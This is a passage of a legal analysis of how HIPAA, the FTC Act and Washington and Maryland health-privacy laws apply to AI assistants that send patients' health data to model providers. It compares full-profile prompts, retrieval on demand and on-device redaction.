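Maria is 58, so COPPA doesn't protect her. If she lives in the United States, people would expect the federal Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) to protect her diagnosis. Its privacy rule applies to health plans, clearinghouses that process claims, and doctors, pharmacies and other health care providers that bill electronically. It also applies to their business associates, which are companies that handle patient data for them.

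HIPAA can therefore cover an assistant in one arrangement but not in another. If Maria's pharmacy hires the deployer to run the assistant for its customers, the deployer is a business associate. If Maria downloads the app herself and has the pharmacy send it her records, HIPAA generally stops applying to the records once the app receives them.

HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule requires reasonable efforts to limit the patient data an organization uses, discloses or requests to what the purpose needs. The organization may not use or disclose a patient's entire medical record without a specific justification. For routine disclosures, it needs a standard procedure that limits the data. A table of permitted fields for each kind of task would fit this requirement well, while sending all twelve of Maria's facts with a breakfast reminder would be hard to justify.

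The minimum-necessary rule has an exception for treatment. A doctor who refers Maria to a specialist doesn't have to cut her record down first, because the specialist may need something the doctor would have left out. The case for the full profile uses the same reasoning, and a clinic might argue that its assistant also helps to treat her. But the exception covers only disclosures to a health care provider, or requests by one, and a company that runs a model isn't a health care provider. HIPAA also exempts disclosures to the patient herself, which covers the answer Maria reads but not the prompt that produced it. The narrower reading of the treatment exception fits the text better, so a clinic should plan for the minimum-necessary rule to apply to its prompts.

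The clinic also needs a contract with each business associate, and each business associate needs one with its subcontractors. If the deployer sends patient data through a gateway and a reseller, the chain of contracts has to reach the company that runs the model. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) treats a cloud company as a business associate even if it stores only encrypted data and has no key. An inference provider reads the full prompt, so zero data retention (ZDR) is unlikely to remove the need for a contract. The standard contracts may not cover all the features the clinic wants. For example, OpenAI's and Anthropic's exclude some kinds of memory.

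### Two routes out of HIPAA

HIPAA doesn't apply to de-identified data, and it allows two methods of de-identification. In expert determination, a qualified person concludes that the risk of an expected recipient identifying someone is very small, and documents the analysis. Safe Harbor requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most places smaller than a state, dates more precise than a year, phone numbers and insurance numbers. Under Safe Harbor, the organization must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining data to identify the patient.

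Safe Harbor also covers identifiers of relatives and employers. For Maria's profile, it would require removing her name, address, phone number, insurance number, employer and daughter's name, the same six facts that a filter on her phone would replace. Her age, diabetes, dose, allergy, past depression and waking time could stay. The model would still have every clinical fact it needs to answer the question about amoxicillin, and the provider would receive no protected health information. Under the European data protection authorities' draft position, however, the same prompt would still be personal data if the provider was working for the deployer.

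This is a strong reason to redact, but redaction is easy to get wrong. If Maria types that she saw her dentist on December 2 in a named town, the prompt no longer qualifies as de-identified. Safe Harbor also allows the clinic to replace her name with a code that lets it find her again, but not a code derived from information about her. A random placeholder such as "[NAME1]" should pass, but encrypting her name, as Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' system does, probably wouldn't unless an expert approved it.

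Safe Harbor also predates AI agents that can identify people from redacted text. Under HHS's guidance, merely knowing about re-identification research doesn't count as actual knowledge that a particular patient is identifiable, so a clinic could read about these agents and still rely on the list of 18 identifiers. That is probably fine for a short question about an antibiotic, but expert determination would be more convincing for months of conversation.

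### Apps outside HIPAA

When Maria downloads the app herself, the main federal law is the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. The Act has no general data minimization rule, so how it applies depends heavily on what the deployer promised. In 2023 the FTC reached a $7.8 million settlement with the online therapy company BetterHelp, which it had accused of sharing health data with advertisers after promising to keep the data private. A deployer that promises not to share health data and then uses a gateway that forwards prompts to third parties could face a similar complaint.

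The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule covers electronic health records outside HIPAA that can draw on several sources and that a company manages mainly for the individual. Maria's profile combines her own answers with data from her pharmacy, so it almost certainly qualifies. If somebody acquires identifiable health data from it without her authorization, the deployer has to notify her within 60 days and also notify the FTC. An inference provider that discovers such a breach has to tell the deployer.

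Since 2024 the rule's definition of a breach has explicitly included unauthorized disclosures by the company itself, as well as theft. If intruders had copied Maria's profile from one of the inference providers they broke into in 2026, her deployer would probably have had to notify her. The deployer might not have had to if the stolen prompt contained only clinical facts and placeholders, because the rule covers only data that could reasonably identify someone.

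### Washington and Maryland

Washington's My Health My Data Act has applied to most companies since March 2024, with no minimum company size. A company may collect consumer health data only with consent for a specified purpose, or to the extent necessary to provide a product or service the consumer requested. The act defines "collect" to include accessing, inferring and "otherwise processing" the data. Copying Maria's diagnosis from a database into a prompt is processing, so the necessity test applies to each prompt, unlike COPPA's ban on excess collection.

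As under the GDPR, lawyers could dispute whether the service Maria requested is the whole assistant or a single reminder. In Washington, though, a deployer can avoid the dispute by asking for clear consent to include her health profile in every request. If it sends her health facts without consent or necessity, the act lets Maria sue under the state's consumer protection law.

The act also protects people whose data are collected in Washington, even if they live elsewhere. Since "collect" includes processing, a lawyer could argue that the act covers a patient in Ohio whose prompt is processed on a server near Seattle. The state's attorney general has said that an out-of-state company isn't subject to the act just because it stores data in Washington. Running a model on the data is more than storage, so that statement doesn't settle the question.

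Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which has applied to companies' handling of data since April 1, 2026, is stricter on one point. It forbids collecting, processing or sharing sensitive data, even with the consumer's consent, unless this is "strictly necessary" for a specific product or service that the consumer requested. Maria can't agree to have her depression included in every medication reminder if that isn't strictly necessary for the reminder.

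Sensitive data include consumer health data and any personal data about a known child. The definition applies no matter who supplied the information, so it can cover the name of Nora's school, which COPPA doesn't cover because her father typed it into the app. Pip's maker would struggle to show that the school's name is strictly necessary for a child to talk with a fox character.

Many deployers fall outside the act because it generally applies only to companies that handle the data of at least 35,000 Maryland residents a year, or 10,000 if the company makes more than a fifth of its revenue from selling data. Maryland has about 1.8% of the country's population, so an app with 100,000 American users would have about 1,800 there. It would need roughly 1.9 million American users to reach the 35,000 threshold.

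### The three designs under American law

| Law | Full profile in every prompt | Retrieval on demand | On-device redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Possible with parental consent, but unneeded facts may not be integral | Easier to defend each disclosure as integral | The maker may never collect details that stay on the toy |
| HIPAA | Hard to reconcile with the minimum-necessary rule | A table of fields can serve as the standard procedure | Can satisfy Safe Harbor |
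| FTC Act and breach rule | Lawful if the deployer describes it honestly, with more to report after a breach | Same duties, but a breach exposes less | A stolen prompt may not require notice |
| Washington | Safest with explicit consent | Fits the necessity test | May take the prompt outside the act |
| Maryland | Very hard to defend for health facts in routine calls | Best fit for health facts | Helps if the data meet the act's test for de-identification |

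The redaction column applies only if the filter works and the provider can't identify the user in some other way. In Washington and Maryland, a company that claims to have de-identified data must also publicly commit not to re-identify anyone, and must bind recipients to the same commitment. A deployer that only replaces names with placeholders has not met all of these requirements.

Maryland's phrase "strictly necessary", which the statute doesn't define, is the most likely to cause a dispute over retrieval. A deployer could again point to the risk of a missed allergy. The attorney general could accept that argument for medical questions but still object to sending the allergy with the 35 daily calls unrelated to a change of medicine.
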